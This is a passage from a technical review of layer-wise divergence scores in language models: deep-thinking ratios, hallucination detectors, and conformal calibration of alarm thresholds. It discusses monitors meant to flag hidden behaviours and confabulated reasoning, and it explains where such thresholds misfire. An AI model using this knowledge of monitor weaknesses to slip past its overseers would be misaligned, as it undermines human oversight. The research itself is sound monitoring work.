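Length may explain part of the result. Chen and colleagues print two responses from GPT-OSS-120B to the same geometry problem. The wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. The wrong response therefore contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the right one only about 710. In three of the 32 combinations, all with GPT-OSS-120B at its low level, longer responses were more accurate. In the other 29, accuracy had an average correlation of 0.73 with shortness and 0.68 with the ratio. This comparison favours shortness because it removes shortness's worst cases after the results are known, but it shows that the ratio's overall lead depends on a few combinations. Comparing responses of similar length would help show whether the ratio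 predicts accuracy independently of length.

### Choosing responses by their first 50 tokens

Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among responses to the same question, a more demanding test. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 responses, computes the ratio over the first 50 tokens of each, finishes only the half with the highest ratios, and takes a majority vote. The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level (left) and Qwen3-4B-Thinking (right).

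| Responses that vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7 / 86.7 | 92.7 / 93.3 | 80.0 / 63.3 | 73.8 / 67.8 |
| Shortest half | 87.3 / 90.0 | 88.0 / 90.0 | 77.3 / 63.3 | 73.3 / 68.2 |
| Highest self-certainty | 87.3 / 86.7 | 91.3 / 90.0 | 78.0 / 63.3 | 76.0 / 68.2 |
| Highest ratio (Think@n) | 94.7 / 90.0 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 80.0 / 66.7 | 74.7 / 69.7 |

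Think@n matched or beat the full vote every time while generating about half as many tokens. Selecting shorter responses cannot explain this, because the published token counts imply that the responses it selected were about as long as the average response in all eight comparisons.

The gains are small. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. For the full vote by GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, Chen and colleagues give 92.7% in one place and 90.0% in another. That 2.7-point difference is larger than the 2 points Think@n gained on the same test. The comparison also doesn't include a vote among 24 randomly chosen responses. Any rule that drops half the responses early saves about half the tokens, and a random half might have done almost as well as the full set.

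On AIME 2025, the method scored highest, at 94.7%, when it used only the first 50 tokens of each response. It scored between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0% with whole responses. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 6,400 tokens per response, so the first 50 are less than 1% of the text, and they often just restate the problem. If the ratio measured effort spent on the solution, including more of the solution should have improved the score. The choice of opening may matter, or the differences may be noise, since a single token changes a ratio over 50 tokens by 2 percentage points.

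### The effect of the settings

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold and the depth fraction $\rho$ by testing different values on GPT-OSS-20B, at its high reasoning level, on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy rose only slightly with the ratio at a threshold of 0.25, and more clearly at 0.5 and 0.75. Changing $\rho$ between 0.8 and 0.95 shifted the ratios, but accuracy still rose with them.

Their comment on $\rho$ contradicts their formula. They write that a lower $\rho$ restricts deep thinking to a narrower band of deeper layers and reduces the ratio. But in a model with 36 layers, the band includes layers 29 to 36 when $\rho=0.8$ and only layers 35 and 36 when $\rho=0.95$. A token that settles at layer 32 counts only in the first case, so lowering $\rho$ raises the ratio or leaves it unchanged. Their published algorithm agrees with the formula, which suggests that the mistake is in the comment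 and not in the results.

### Why KL divergence did worse

For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level, Chen and colleagues replaced the JSD with the KL divergence, with the final distribution as the first argument. The correlation with accuracy was 0.869 on AIME 2025 and 0.895 on HMMT 2025 with the JSD, but −0.698 and 0.409 with KL. Their main results for the same model give slightly different JSD values, 0.862 and 0.941. Cosine distance between the layers' vectors gave correlations of 0.633 and 0.172.

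They suggest that KL can become artificially small because early layers spread their probability over many tokens that later layers drive almost to zero. With the final distribution first, this is wrong for any token that the model predicts confidently. If an early layer is uniform over a vocabulary of size $|V|$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\log_2|V|-H(P).$$

If the early distribution is uniform over 100,000 tokens and the final distribution is certain of one of them, the divergence is 16.6 bits. The divergence is small only if the final distribution is also nearly uniform.

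The settings are a more likely cause, because the KL version kept the 0.5 threshold that suited the JSD. Suppose again that the final distribution is certain of one token. The JSD falls to 0.5 bits once a layer gives that token a probability of about 0.29, but KL falls to 0.5 bits only at about 0.71. A token whose probability rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last layers therefore counts as settled before those layers under the JSD but as deep-thinking under KL. In this case both measures depend only on that token's probability, so a KL threshold of about 1.8 bits would classify every such token as the JSD does.

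A matching threshold would not remove every difference between KL and the JSD. If a late layer is 98% confident in one of three tokens and the final distribution is uniform over them, the KL divergence is about 2.9 bits and the JSD about 0.4, so only KL would detect this late loss of confidence. If wrong responses contain more such tokens, that could help explain the negative correlation. The experiment therefore shows only that KL worked badly with these settings. A fairer comparison would use a separate set of questions to choose a threshold for each measure.

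### More reasoning with less late settling

Within one model setting, a higher ratio usually went with higher accuracy, but between settings the relationship reversed. On AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate at higher reasoning levels but had lower ratios. The levels used the same weights and differed only in the instruction given to the model.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher levels replace some of the work done across layers with longer chains of reasoning. They also point out that a longer response increases the denominator of the ratio. But length alone would not lower the ratio if the additional tokens had the same mix of settling depths as the rest, so they must settle earlier on average.

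Repetition could produce this effect. In one plotted example, the answer "13" settles late when it first appears and gradually earlier as the model repeats it. Common function words also settle early, while the tokens after "+" and "=" settle late. A long response that restates its intermediate results would then have a low ratio, even if each new result settled just as late. The ratio may partly measure how much of a response is new, which would also fit the low ratio of the long, unsuccessful attempt at the geometry problem.

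### When most tokens settle late

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, applied the measure to three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. They used 200 problems each in mathematics, programming, logic and everyday knowledge. They kept the threshold of 0.5 and the depth fraction of 0.85, but they required the divergence to stay below the threshold and applied the final normalization, which Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out.

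Between 46% and 76% of all tokens were counted as deep-thinking. Yauw and colleagues conclude that the measure selects too many tokens to be informative by itself. The most frequent deep-thinking tokens were punctuation marks, spaces and function words such as "the". Any set that contains half of a text will contain many common tokens, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that function words settle early. The share of each word's occurrences that settle late would be more informative.

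They then looked for tokens where the last layer's vector had an unusually strong statistical link to the correct answer. Depending on the model and kind of problem, 63% to 94% of these tokens were also deep-thinking. Yauw and colleagues interpret this as evidence that tokens relevant to the answer need deep computation. However, 46% to 76% of randomly chosen tokens would also be deep-thinking. The higher observed percentages suggest a real association, but the 63%, from the Llama model on programming problems, may be close to chance.

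The way Yauw and colleagues calculated the JSD could have raised their counts. They report that they follow the implementation in SciPy, a Python library whose function returns the square root of the JSD, in nats by default. Comparing that value directly with 0.5 would set the threshold at 0.25 nats, or about 0.36 bits, so more tokens would count as deep-thinking than with a threshold of 0.5 bits. They do not state whether they squared the result. They also did not compare the ratio with accuracy, so their study does not test the correlation that Chen and colleagues found.

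### Late divergence in faulty reasoning

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for individual steps where reasoning goes wrong. For each step, they measured the JSD between the final distribution and the distribution at each of several later layers, then averaged it over those layers and the step's tokens. They call this average a reasoning score and interpret a low value as shallow pattern matching.

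To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to 300 school mathematics problems and kept only the responses in which a 7-billion-parameter model still reached the right answer. GPT-4o then judged in which steps the remark had misled the model. Those steps had significantly lower scores. But a step that uses an irrelevant remark probably copies words from it, and copied text tends to settle early anyway. The scores could therefore differ even if the model reasoned just as deeply in both kinds of step.

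Very high scores may also be a bad sign. Sun and colleagues looked at responses that ended in a wrong answer and selected steps where the score jumped to an extreme value. The step before the jump was more often consistent with the correct answer than the step at the jump. They interpret this as overthinking, with the model revising something that was already right. Since they looked for extreme jumps only in responses with wrong answers, the result does not show how often such jumps are harmless in responses with correct answers.

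The scores of failed responses also varied more from step to step in the first half of the reasoning. A detector combined the average score with this variation, the attention from later steps to steps with unusual scores, and the correlation between a step's score and how improbable its text was under the model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.80 across two models and three kinds of question. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it did better than GPT-4o as a judge on mathematics (0.80 against 0.75) but worse on science (0.65 against 0.70).

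In five of these six cases, the best weight for the average score was zero. Sun and colleagues allowed only weights from 0 to 1, so a high average could never count in a response's favor. If high averages accompanied correct answers, the best weight would have been negative, and zero was the closest value allowed. The result is therefore consistent with both no relationship and the positive relationship between late revision and correct answers that Chen and colleagues report. The search also compared 14,641 combinations of weights, with as few as 57 questions in the mathematics set, so some of the chosen weights may reflect chance.

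Sun and colleagues also trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters using a reward based on the score, with a limit to discourage extreme values. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training on final answers in eight of ten comparisons, equal in one and slightly lower in one. On AIME 2024, it rose from 33.3% to 36.7% for one model and from 3.3% to 13.3% for the other, gains of one and three problems out of 30.

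## Why one threshold does not fit all models

An alarm based on any of these scores needs a threshold, and a threshold that works for one model can fail on another. Under Hu's settling rule, for example, the share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% to 85% across six models. Scores vary partly because models and texts differ, and partly because researchers compute and report the scores differently.

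### Units and vocabulary

A threshold of 0.5 bits equals 0.35 nats, and a threshold of 0.5 nats equals 0.72 bits. Chen and colleagues do not state the unit of their JSD thresholds, but one of them, 0.75, is possible only in bits. If someone repeats their method with a library that returns nats and keeps the usual threshold of 0.5, a layer will count as settled at a lower probability. When the final distribution is certain of one token, the layer needs to give that token a probability of only about 0.12, instead of 0.29.

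KL divergence has no maximum, so the unit of a threshold is harder to infer. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to have hidden behaviours, uses the divergence at layer 50 to select the positions in a text where the logit lens might be informative. It tested thresholds from 1 to 15 on 12 models and found that a threshold of 12 worked best, but it does not state the unit. If the final distribution is certain of one token, a divergence of 12 means that layer 50 gave that token a probability of 1 in 4,096 (in bits) or about 1 in 163,000 (in nats). The probability in nats is lower than a uniform guess would give over any vocabulary smaller than about 163,000 tokens. *AuditBench* also chose the threshold to find evidence of hidden behaviour, not to limit false alarms, so it would be a poor default for a monitor in either unit.

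Vocabulary size matters when a layer spreads its probability over many tokens. If the layer's distribution is uniform and the final distribution puts all its probability on one token, the divergence between them is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Vocabularies range from 32,000 tokens in the models trained for *Lngram* to about 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3 (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025).

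| Model | Vocabulary | Divergence of a uniform layer, nats | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lngram test models | 32,000 | 10.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| gpt-oss | 201,088 | 12.2 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 | about 262,000 | 12.5 | 18.0 |

The difference between GPT-2 and gpt-oss is 1.4 nats, or 13% of GPT-2's value. This modest effect shrinks as the readout becomes more concentrated. It barely changes the JSD, which here is within 0.001 bits of its maximum for all five vocabularies.

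A different vocabulary also splits the text differently, which can matter more. Suppose one model splits a name into four tokens that score 8, 1, 1 and 1 nats, because the first token is hard to predict and the rest follow from it. The average is 2.75 nats. A model that has the whole name as one token might score it at 8 nats. The two models could process the name in much the same way, yet their scores would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 5 nats.

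### Confidence of the final distribution

The divergence of a uniform layer is $\ln|V|-H(P)$, so each additional nat of entropy in the final distribution $P$ lowers the divergence by one nat. Kishino and colleagues estimate the entropy of their test texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, or about 2 nats per token at four bytes per token. A model that is certain of every token, for example when copying a passage, has a final entropy near zero. This difference of 2 nats is about as large as the whole range in the table.

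Final confidence also matters when the earlier layer has a preference. Suppose the same layer in two models gives a token a probability of 0.3. One model's final distribution gives it 0.95 and the other's gives it 0.6, and in both models the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. The divergences are

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.3}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.7}\approx0.96\text{ nats},\qquad 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}\approx0.19\text{ nats}.$$

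The earlier layers are equally unsure in both models, but the more confident model's KL divergence is five times the other's. A threshold of 0.5 nats would flag only the more confident model.

Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length, often makes the final distribution more confident. This can raise the scores even if the earlier layers don't change. Post-training seems to have less effect on the layer at which the divergence falls. Hu and colleagues compared four Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on three tasks each. Apart from one outlier, the point at which the divergence dropped below half its maximum moved by at most two layers. But this measure is relative to each model's own maximum on each task, so it cannot show a change in the overall size of the divergence.

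### Readout and normalization

A poor readout can raise the score more than a larger vocabulary does. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias of the logit lens alone raises the mean score to 4 bits or more, whereas going from the smallest vocabulary in the table to the largest adds at most 3 bits. The logit lens works much better on some model families than on others, so when researchers use it on several families, its bias may be the largest single reason that one threshold does not fit them all. A tuned lens reduces the bias, but the score then also depends on how well each lens learned to match its model's final distribution.

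Leaving out the final normalization can have an even larger effect, because the logits then grow or shrink with the size of the vector. Suppose a layer's normalized readout gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the final distribution gives the second a probability of 1. The divergence is 2.3 nats. If the entries of the vector have a typical size of 4 and the program skips the normalization, all logits become four times as large (ignoring the learned scale), and the divergence is 8.8 nats. With a typical size of 0.25, it is 1.0 nats. The typical size usually grows with depth, at a rate that differs between models, so subtracting a constant would not correct the error.

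Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out the normalization, which may help explain why their printed responses have a much smaller share of late-settling tokens than Yauw and colleagues found. But the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and settling rules. Yauw and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for all three of their models, although they call it "architecture-specific". They did set a separate kernel width for each architecture in the part of their method that measures a token's statistical link to the answer.

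### Soft-capping and a detector that failed

Some models process the logits once more before the softmax. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on that model family, the final layer applies a soft cap:

$$z' = 30\tanh\left(\frac{z}{30}\right).$$

The cap barely changes small logits, while large ones approach 30 without reaching it. It preserves the order of the tokens, so the top-1 token stays the same, but it reduces the differences between large logits. Without the cap, two tokens with logits of 45 and 42 would have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With it, their logits are about 27.2 and 26.6, and their probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36.

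*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of replacing part of a model's internal state, reports logits this large in Gemma 2. For states halfway between two prompts, the raw logits of the two possible answers had a median size of 42, or 1.4 times the cap. On one measure of how far the readout departs from a linear approximation, Gemma 2 scored 0.061, while other model families scored 0.025 to 0.039. Removing the cap without changing the weights lowered Gemma 2's score to 0.033. The paper concludes that the cap explains most, but not all, of the difference between Gemma 2 and the other families. These halfway states are artificial, so the effect on ordinary text could be smaller.

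A lens program written for other models will leave out the cap at the intermediate layers. In the two-token example, the capped final distribution and an uncapped readout of the same vector differ by 0.46 nats. Comparing the last layer with itself also reveals this mistake.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that detectors with fixed thresholds failed to separate different kinds of mismatch in Gemma 3 27B. At each reasoning step, the readout counts as having reached the correct answer if it gives that answer a probability above 0.3. A step is a mismatch if only the readout or only the written text has reached the answer. The detectors sort mismatches into five overlapping classes, but all 5,880 mismatches in Gemma 3 27B fell into one class, "confabulated steps", in which the probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. According to the paper, soft-capping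 compresses the probabilities, so the other detectors never reach their thresholds.

This explanation is doubtful. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that Gemma 3 replaces Gemma 2's soft-capping with QK-norm, a normalization inside the attention blocks. QK-norm could only replace the cap in those blocks, so the final cap might remain, but Google's *Gemma explained* describes the change under the heading "No softcapping", which suggests that both are gone.

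Even a final logit cap of 30 would not by itself keep an answer's probability low. If one token had a capped logit of 30 and each of the other 262,000 had 15, the first would have a probability above 0.9. The smaller Gemma 3 12B produced a normal spread of classes at the same thresholds: 58.1% of its steps were classed as confabulated, compared with 58.0% across all nine models in the main study. The paper therefore calls the failure specific to the 27B configuration, but it does not explain why only that model's probabilities would be compressed.

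Another possibility is that the readout for Gemma 3 27B was usually stuck near zero. Every step after the text stated the answer would then be a mismatch, and because the probability hardly changed, the program would class it as confabulated. This would also explain why the model's readout never reached the answer two or more steps before the text. A numerical error, a wrong normalization or an answer token with a different spelling could have kept the readout near zero. However, the paper shows one example from this model in which the readout and the text reach the answer together, so the readout was not always stuck.

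Confabulated steps are supposed to be those a model writes after it has settled on an answer. If the readout was stuck, the 5,880 steps are not evidence that this happened. A threshold that does not suit a model can therefore produce thousands of false findings, as well as missed ones. The paper's overall result hardly depends on these steps, since confabulated steps still make up 56.5% of the mismatches when this model is excluded.

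For the other eight models, the same paper provides some of the best evidence that a fixed threshold can transfer between models. As the probability threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the average agreement between readout and text stayed between 0.5555 and 0.5578. The shares of the five classes differed by at most 3.4 percentage points between models based on Qwen 2.5 and the others. The threshold probably matters little here because the probability of an answer tends to jump from near zero to near one, so any threshold in between gives almost the same result. A KL score that declines gradually over the layers has no such jump. Individual models also differed far more than the group averages did, with shares of confabulated steps ranging from 37.4% to 75.4%, excluding Gemma 3 27B.

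### How much models differ from one another

Kishino and colleagues' estimates put many of these differences on a common scale. Their texts average 972 bytes, and they compare layers in 50 popular models.

| Comparison | KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Pythia 410M trained from different random seeds | about 0.1 |
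| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after compressing the weights to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Before and after compressing the weights to 4 bits | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |
| Adjacent layers of one model | 3.0 |

The single values from fine-tuning downwards are medians. The one for adjacent layers hides enormous variation, with a standard deviation of 13.

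It is tempting to multiply these figures by four to get bits per token, but they are not literal divergences. The estimate for two models $p$ and $q$ is half the variance, across texts $x$, of the difference in log-probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\ln p(x)-\ln q(x)\big].$$

Kishino and colleagues then divide by the average text length. The approximation is accurate when the differences are well below 1 nat, but a value of 0.44 bits per byte corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24 nats per text. Spread over roughly 243 tokens, that is only 0.1 nats per token. This small difference is plausible for 8-bit compression, which usually changes a model's behaviour very little. A literal divergence of 0.44 bits per byte is much less plausible, because it would be 62% of the entropy of the text. The variance also does not include any difference that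 is the same for all texts. If one layer predicted every text better than the layer below by the same amount, the estimated divergence between them would be zero.

Two copies of a model that differ only in their random seed are much more similar than two models of different types, so chance in training is probably a minor cause of mismatched thresholds. Compressing a model changes it about as much as fine-tuning does, so both are equally good reasons to distrust an old threshold.

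Within the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral types, 8-bit compression also shifted the log-probabilities of the texts in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.98 between models, compared with 0.67 for random sets of models. Models of the same type also had similar profiles of divergence between adjacent layers. A threshold from one Llama model is therefore more likely to suit another Llama model than a Qwen model. But Kishino and colleagues did not measure the divergence from the final layer or test any threshold, and models with similar profiles can still have different false-alarm rates at the same threshold.

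### Depth and architecture

Models also differ in their number of layers. Layer 24 is 86% of the way through a model with 28 layers and 38% of the way through one with 64. Researchers therefore often compare positions by relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total. In Hu and colleagues' Qwen models, for example, the divergence halves at a relative depth of 75% to 95%, which can be anywhere from the 21st to the 61st layer, depending on the model.

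Expressing each layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth does not make the curves the same. The divergence reached half its maximum at 75% to 89% of the depth in the smaller models, excluding the outlier, and at 86% to 93% in the larger ones. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers, so using relative depth cannot remove any difference between their curves. Some processes may also occupy a fixed number of layers at the end of a model. If confidence changes over the last two layers in two models, the change takes up 7% of the depth in a model with 28 layers and 3% in one with 64.

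Relative depth puts the layers of different models on a common scale, but it does not change the height of the curve. A threshold of 2 nats at 80% of the depth can still flag 5% of tokens in one model and half of them in another. Units, vocabulary, final confidence, normalization and readout quality all still affect the measured divergence.

The number of layers can also change the score. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the logits. If a model makes the same total change in twice as many equal steps, the divergence between adjacent layers drops to about a quarter. But if the score is the maximum over all layers, each additional layer adds another chance of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1% at each layer and independent layers, a 28-layer model would flag 25% of normal tokens and a 64-layer model 47%. Real layers are far from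 independent, so the actual rates would be lower, but they would usually still rise with the number of layers.

*Lngram* shows that architecture can change how the divergence varies across layers even when the number of layers, tokenizer and training data stay the same. The paper compares two 24-layer models with about the same total number of parameters, one of which has a memory module for looking up short patterns in two layers. With the final distribution as the first argument, the model with the memory module had a higher divergence at layer 1 but a lower one at most middle and later layers.

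The researchers also used an index of how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs to compare the layers' vectors across the two models. Many middle layers of the model with the memory were most similar to layers two or three places higher in the ordinary model, a shift of about 10% of the total depth. A threshold set at a middle layer of the ordinary model would therefore flag fewer tokens in the model with the memory, whether or not its layers conflict less. The researchers compared only one pair of models, so their results don't show how much the curve would vary between two training runs of the same design.

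### Prompt domain

A threshold can also fail on the same model when the text changes. Suppose that at some layer the tokens in names average 6 nats and all other tokens average 1 nat. A text in which 5% of the tokens belong to names then averages 1.25 nats, and one with 30% averages 2.5 nats, although the average for each kind of token is the same in both texts. Code, repetitive text and passages copied from the prompt would shift the overall average in a similar way. Instructions can also have an effect. In gpt-oss, the share of late-settling tokens changed with the requested level of reasoning.

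Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of the domain depends on the model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the divergence fell below half its maximum four layers later on competition mathematics than on everyday reasoning. In each of the three 7-billion-parameter models, it fell below half at the same layer on every task. Kishino and colleagues found that a second random sample from the same collection of texts gave almost the same divergences between Pythia checkpoints (correlation 0.99), but they did not test other kinds of text. A threshold can therefore be stable across random samples of one collection and still be wrong for a different kind of prompt.

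## How to calibrate a threshold for one model

A threshold should come from running the model it will monitor on the kind of text that model will process in use. Calibration needs only normal responses, not examples of disagreement, and a program can score the responses automatically.

### Standardizing the score

The first step puts the scores of different layers and kinds of token on one scale. Run the model on normal text, compute the divergence $d$ of every token at each layer $l$ of interest, and sort the tokens into types $g$, such as function words, numbers and names. Then record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each combination of layer and type. The standardized score of a new token is

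$$z=\frac{d-\mu_{l,g}}{\sigma_{l,g}}.$$

Suppose that at layer 20 the tokens in names average 6 nats with a standard deviation of 2, and determiners average 1 nat with a standard deviation of 0.5. A divergence of 4 nats then gives a standardized score of −1 for a name and 6 for a determiner. A threshold of 5 nats on the raw divergence would flag a typical name, at 6 nats, and miss the unusual determiner, at 4. Standardizing also keeps the bottom layers from dominating a maximum over layers. A program must be able to assign the token types while the model is running.

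The threshold for $z$ has to come from the scores themselves, because taking it from a table of the normal distribution is risky. KL divergences cannot fall below zero and often have a long upper tail. In an exponential distribution, which has this shape, about 1 value in 55 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1 in 740 in a normal distribution.

### A conformal threshold

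Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for detecting outliers. It uses a calibration set of $n$ normal examples, which must be separate from the text used for standardizing. Sort their scores and set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, with

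$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 normal scores and a target of 1%, $k$ is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The alarm flags any new example that scores above the 990th smallest.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes a new normal example from the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000. Ties can only make a false alarm less likely. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the accuracy of the lens.

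A target of 1% requires at least 99 examples. With 98, the formula sets the threshold to the 99th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so no threshold can give the guarantee.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. The threshold from any particular set of 999 examples has a true false-alarm rate somewhat above or below 1%, and Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this rate. It lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten. With 9,999 examples, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples enough for most purposes, but they illustrate this with an error rate of 10%, for which the relative uncertainty is much smaller. To be fairly sure of staying below 1%, one can use the 995th smallest score instead, which lowers the expected rate to 0.5% and keeps the true rate below 1% with a probability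 of about 97%.

Bad examples in the calibration set raise the threshold. Suppose 50 of the 999 supposedly normal examples are bad and have the 50 highest scores. If the threshold is the 990th smallest score, it then comes from a bad example, and the alarm will miss about 80% of similar bad examples.

An overall rate of 1% can also vary widely across groups of tokens. If names make up 5% of tokens, the alarm could flag 20% of names and nothing else. Where this matters, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a separate threshold for each group. At a 1% target, each group then needs at least 99 examples of its own. Standardizing makes the groups more alike but does not guarantee equal rates.

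### One score per response

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 1,000 scores are equally likely in any order. Independent examples from the same source meet this condition, but tokens from one response don't, because they share a prompt and a topic and each depends on the ones before it. If 999 calibration tokens come from two long essays and the next response is a computer program, the program's tokens can't be treated as if they had been shuffled together with the essays' tokens.

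Taking one random token from each of 999 independent responses would restore the guarantee, but only for one random token of a new response. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per token, a normal response of 1,000 tokens contains ten flags on average, whether or not the tokens are independent. Nearly every response contains at least one flag if the tokens are independent, but as few as 1% of responses could contain all the flags if they always occur together. The rate per token is therefore a poor guide to how many normal responses will set off the alarm.

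The solution is to give each response a single score, such as the highest standardized score among its tokens. With 999 normal responses, the threshold for a target of 1% is again the 990th smallest score. The target now applies to whole responses, so dependence between the tokens of a response no longer matters.

```
Input:   normal responses, divided at random into sets A and B
         the layers to monitor and a rule that gives each token a type
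         target false-alarm rate a, for example 0.01
Output:  threshold q for a whole response

for each layer l and token type g:
    m[l,g], s[l,g] = mean and standard deviation of the divergence in A
for each response i in B:
    r[i] = largest (d - m[l,g]) / s[l,g] over its tokens and layers
n = number of responses in B
k = (n + 1) · (1 - a), rounded up
q = k-th smallest of r[1..n]     (if k > n, collect more responses)

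in use: flag a response as soon as any token exceeds q at any layer
```

The maximum KL divergence in a response tends to grow with the response's length. If tokens were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of responses with 1,000 tokens would flag nearly 10% of those with 10,000. A calibration set with a realistic mix of lengths keeps the overall false alarm rate at 1%, but most of the false alarms will be in long responses. Scoring only the first 1,000 tokens of each response avoids this. Responses from the same conversation depend on each other, so the calibration set should contain only one response per conversation.

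Using the maximum also makes the alarm less sensitive. If tokens are independent and each response has 1,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 1% per response corresponds to flagging about one normal token in 100,000. The threshold is then so high that a bad response with many moderately unusual tokens could stay below it.

### Risk control in early-exit models

Early-exit models pose a similar problem. They save time by skipping the remaining layers once an intermediate prediction seems good enough. They do this token by token, but users care about the quality of the whole response. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) calibrates the token threshold against a limit on quality loss in whole responses.

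The model is an eight-layer version of Google's T5, trained to make predictions at every layer. For each token, it stops at the first layer where a confidence score reaches the threshold $\lambda$. The loss for each prompt measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the response differs from the one the full model would have written. Each prompt contributes one loss, however many tokens the response has. The aim is for calibration to have a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ of producing a threshold that keeps the average loss at or below a tolerance $\delta$.

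For the search, Schuster and colleagues use a method from *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. They start with the most cautious threshold and compute its average loss $\bar L$ on $n$ calibration prompts. The hypothesis is that the true average loss exceeds $\delta$, and a valid p-value for it is

$$p=e^{-2n\,(\max(0,\;\delta-\bar L))^2}.$$

If $p$ is at most $\epsilon$, the threshold passes and the procedure tests the next, less cautious one. At the first failure, it stops and uses the last threshold that passed. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids the added risk of accepting a bad threshold by luck that comes from trying many and keeping the best.

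The formula also shows how much data such a guarantee needs. With a tolerance of 0.1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and 1,000 prompts, a threshold passes only if its average loss is at most about 0.061. With 100 prompts, even a loss of zero gives a p-value of 0.14, so nothing passes. (In practice, Schuster and colleagues use a tighter bound.)

They compared three confidence scores. The table gives the average number of layers used per token, out of eight, at a tolerance of 0.1.

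| Confidence score | Summarizing news | Translation | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two probabilities | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Cosine similarity of adjacent layers' vectors | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |

All three come with the same guarantee, but the comparison between layers saved no computation in summarizing and almost none in translation, because calibration met the guarantee by almost never letting the model stop early. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern when it uses Learn then Test to cut short the written reasoning of newer models. Risk stayed under control with every confidence signal, but some saved more tokens than others.

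Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, distinguish a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets from one that holds with high probability for the set actually drawn. For the weaker kind, they choose the least cautious threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\epsilon,$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on the calibration set, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated risk. Applied to an alarm, the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. With 999 normal responses and a tolerance of 1%, the calibration set may contain at most nine false alarms, which again puts the threshold at the 990th smallest score.

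The same formula works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases when the threshold is raised. For example, the loss can be the share of a response's tokens that the alarm flags. If this share averages no more than 0.9% over the 999 calibration responses, its expected value in a new response is at most 1%. This controls the rate per token without assuming that tokens are independent, and it uses the divergence at every token of a long response instead of only the maximum.

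On ImageNet photographs, with 100 calibration examples and a tolerated accuracy loss of 5 percentage points, four image classifiers skipped fewer layers under the stronger guarantee, an average of about 46% compared with about 61% under the weaker one. Jazbec and colleagues list as limitations that their method uses a single threshold for all layers and assumes that new examples come from the same source as the calibration set.

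### Stopping at a fixed KL divergence

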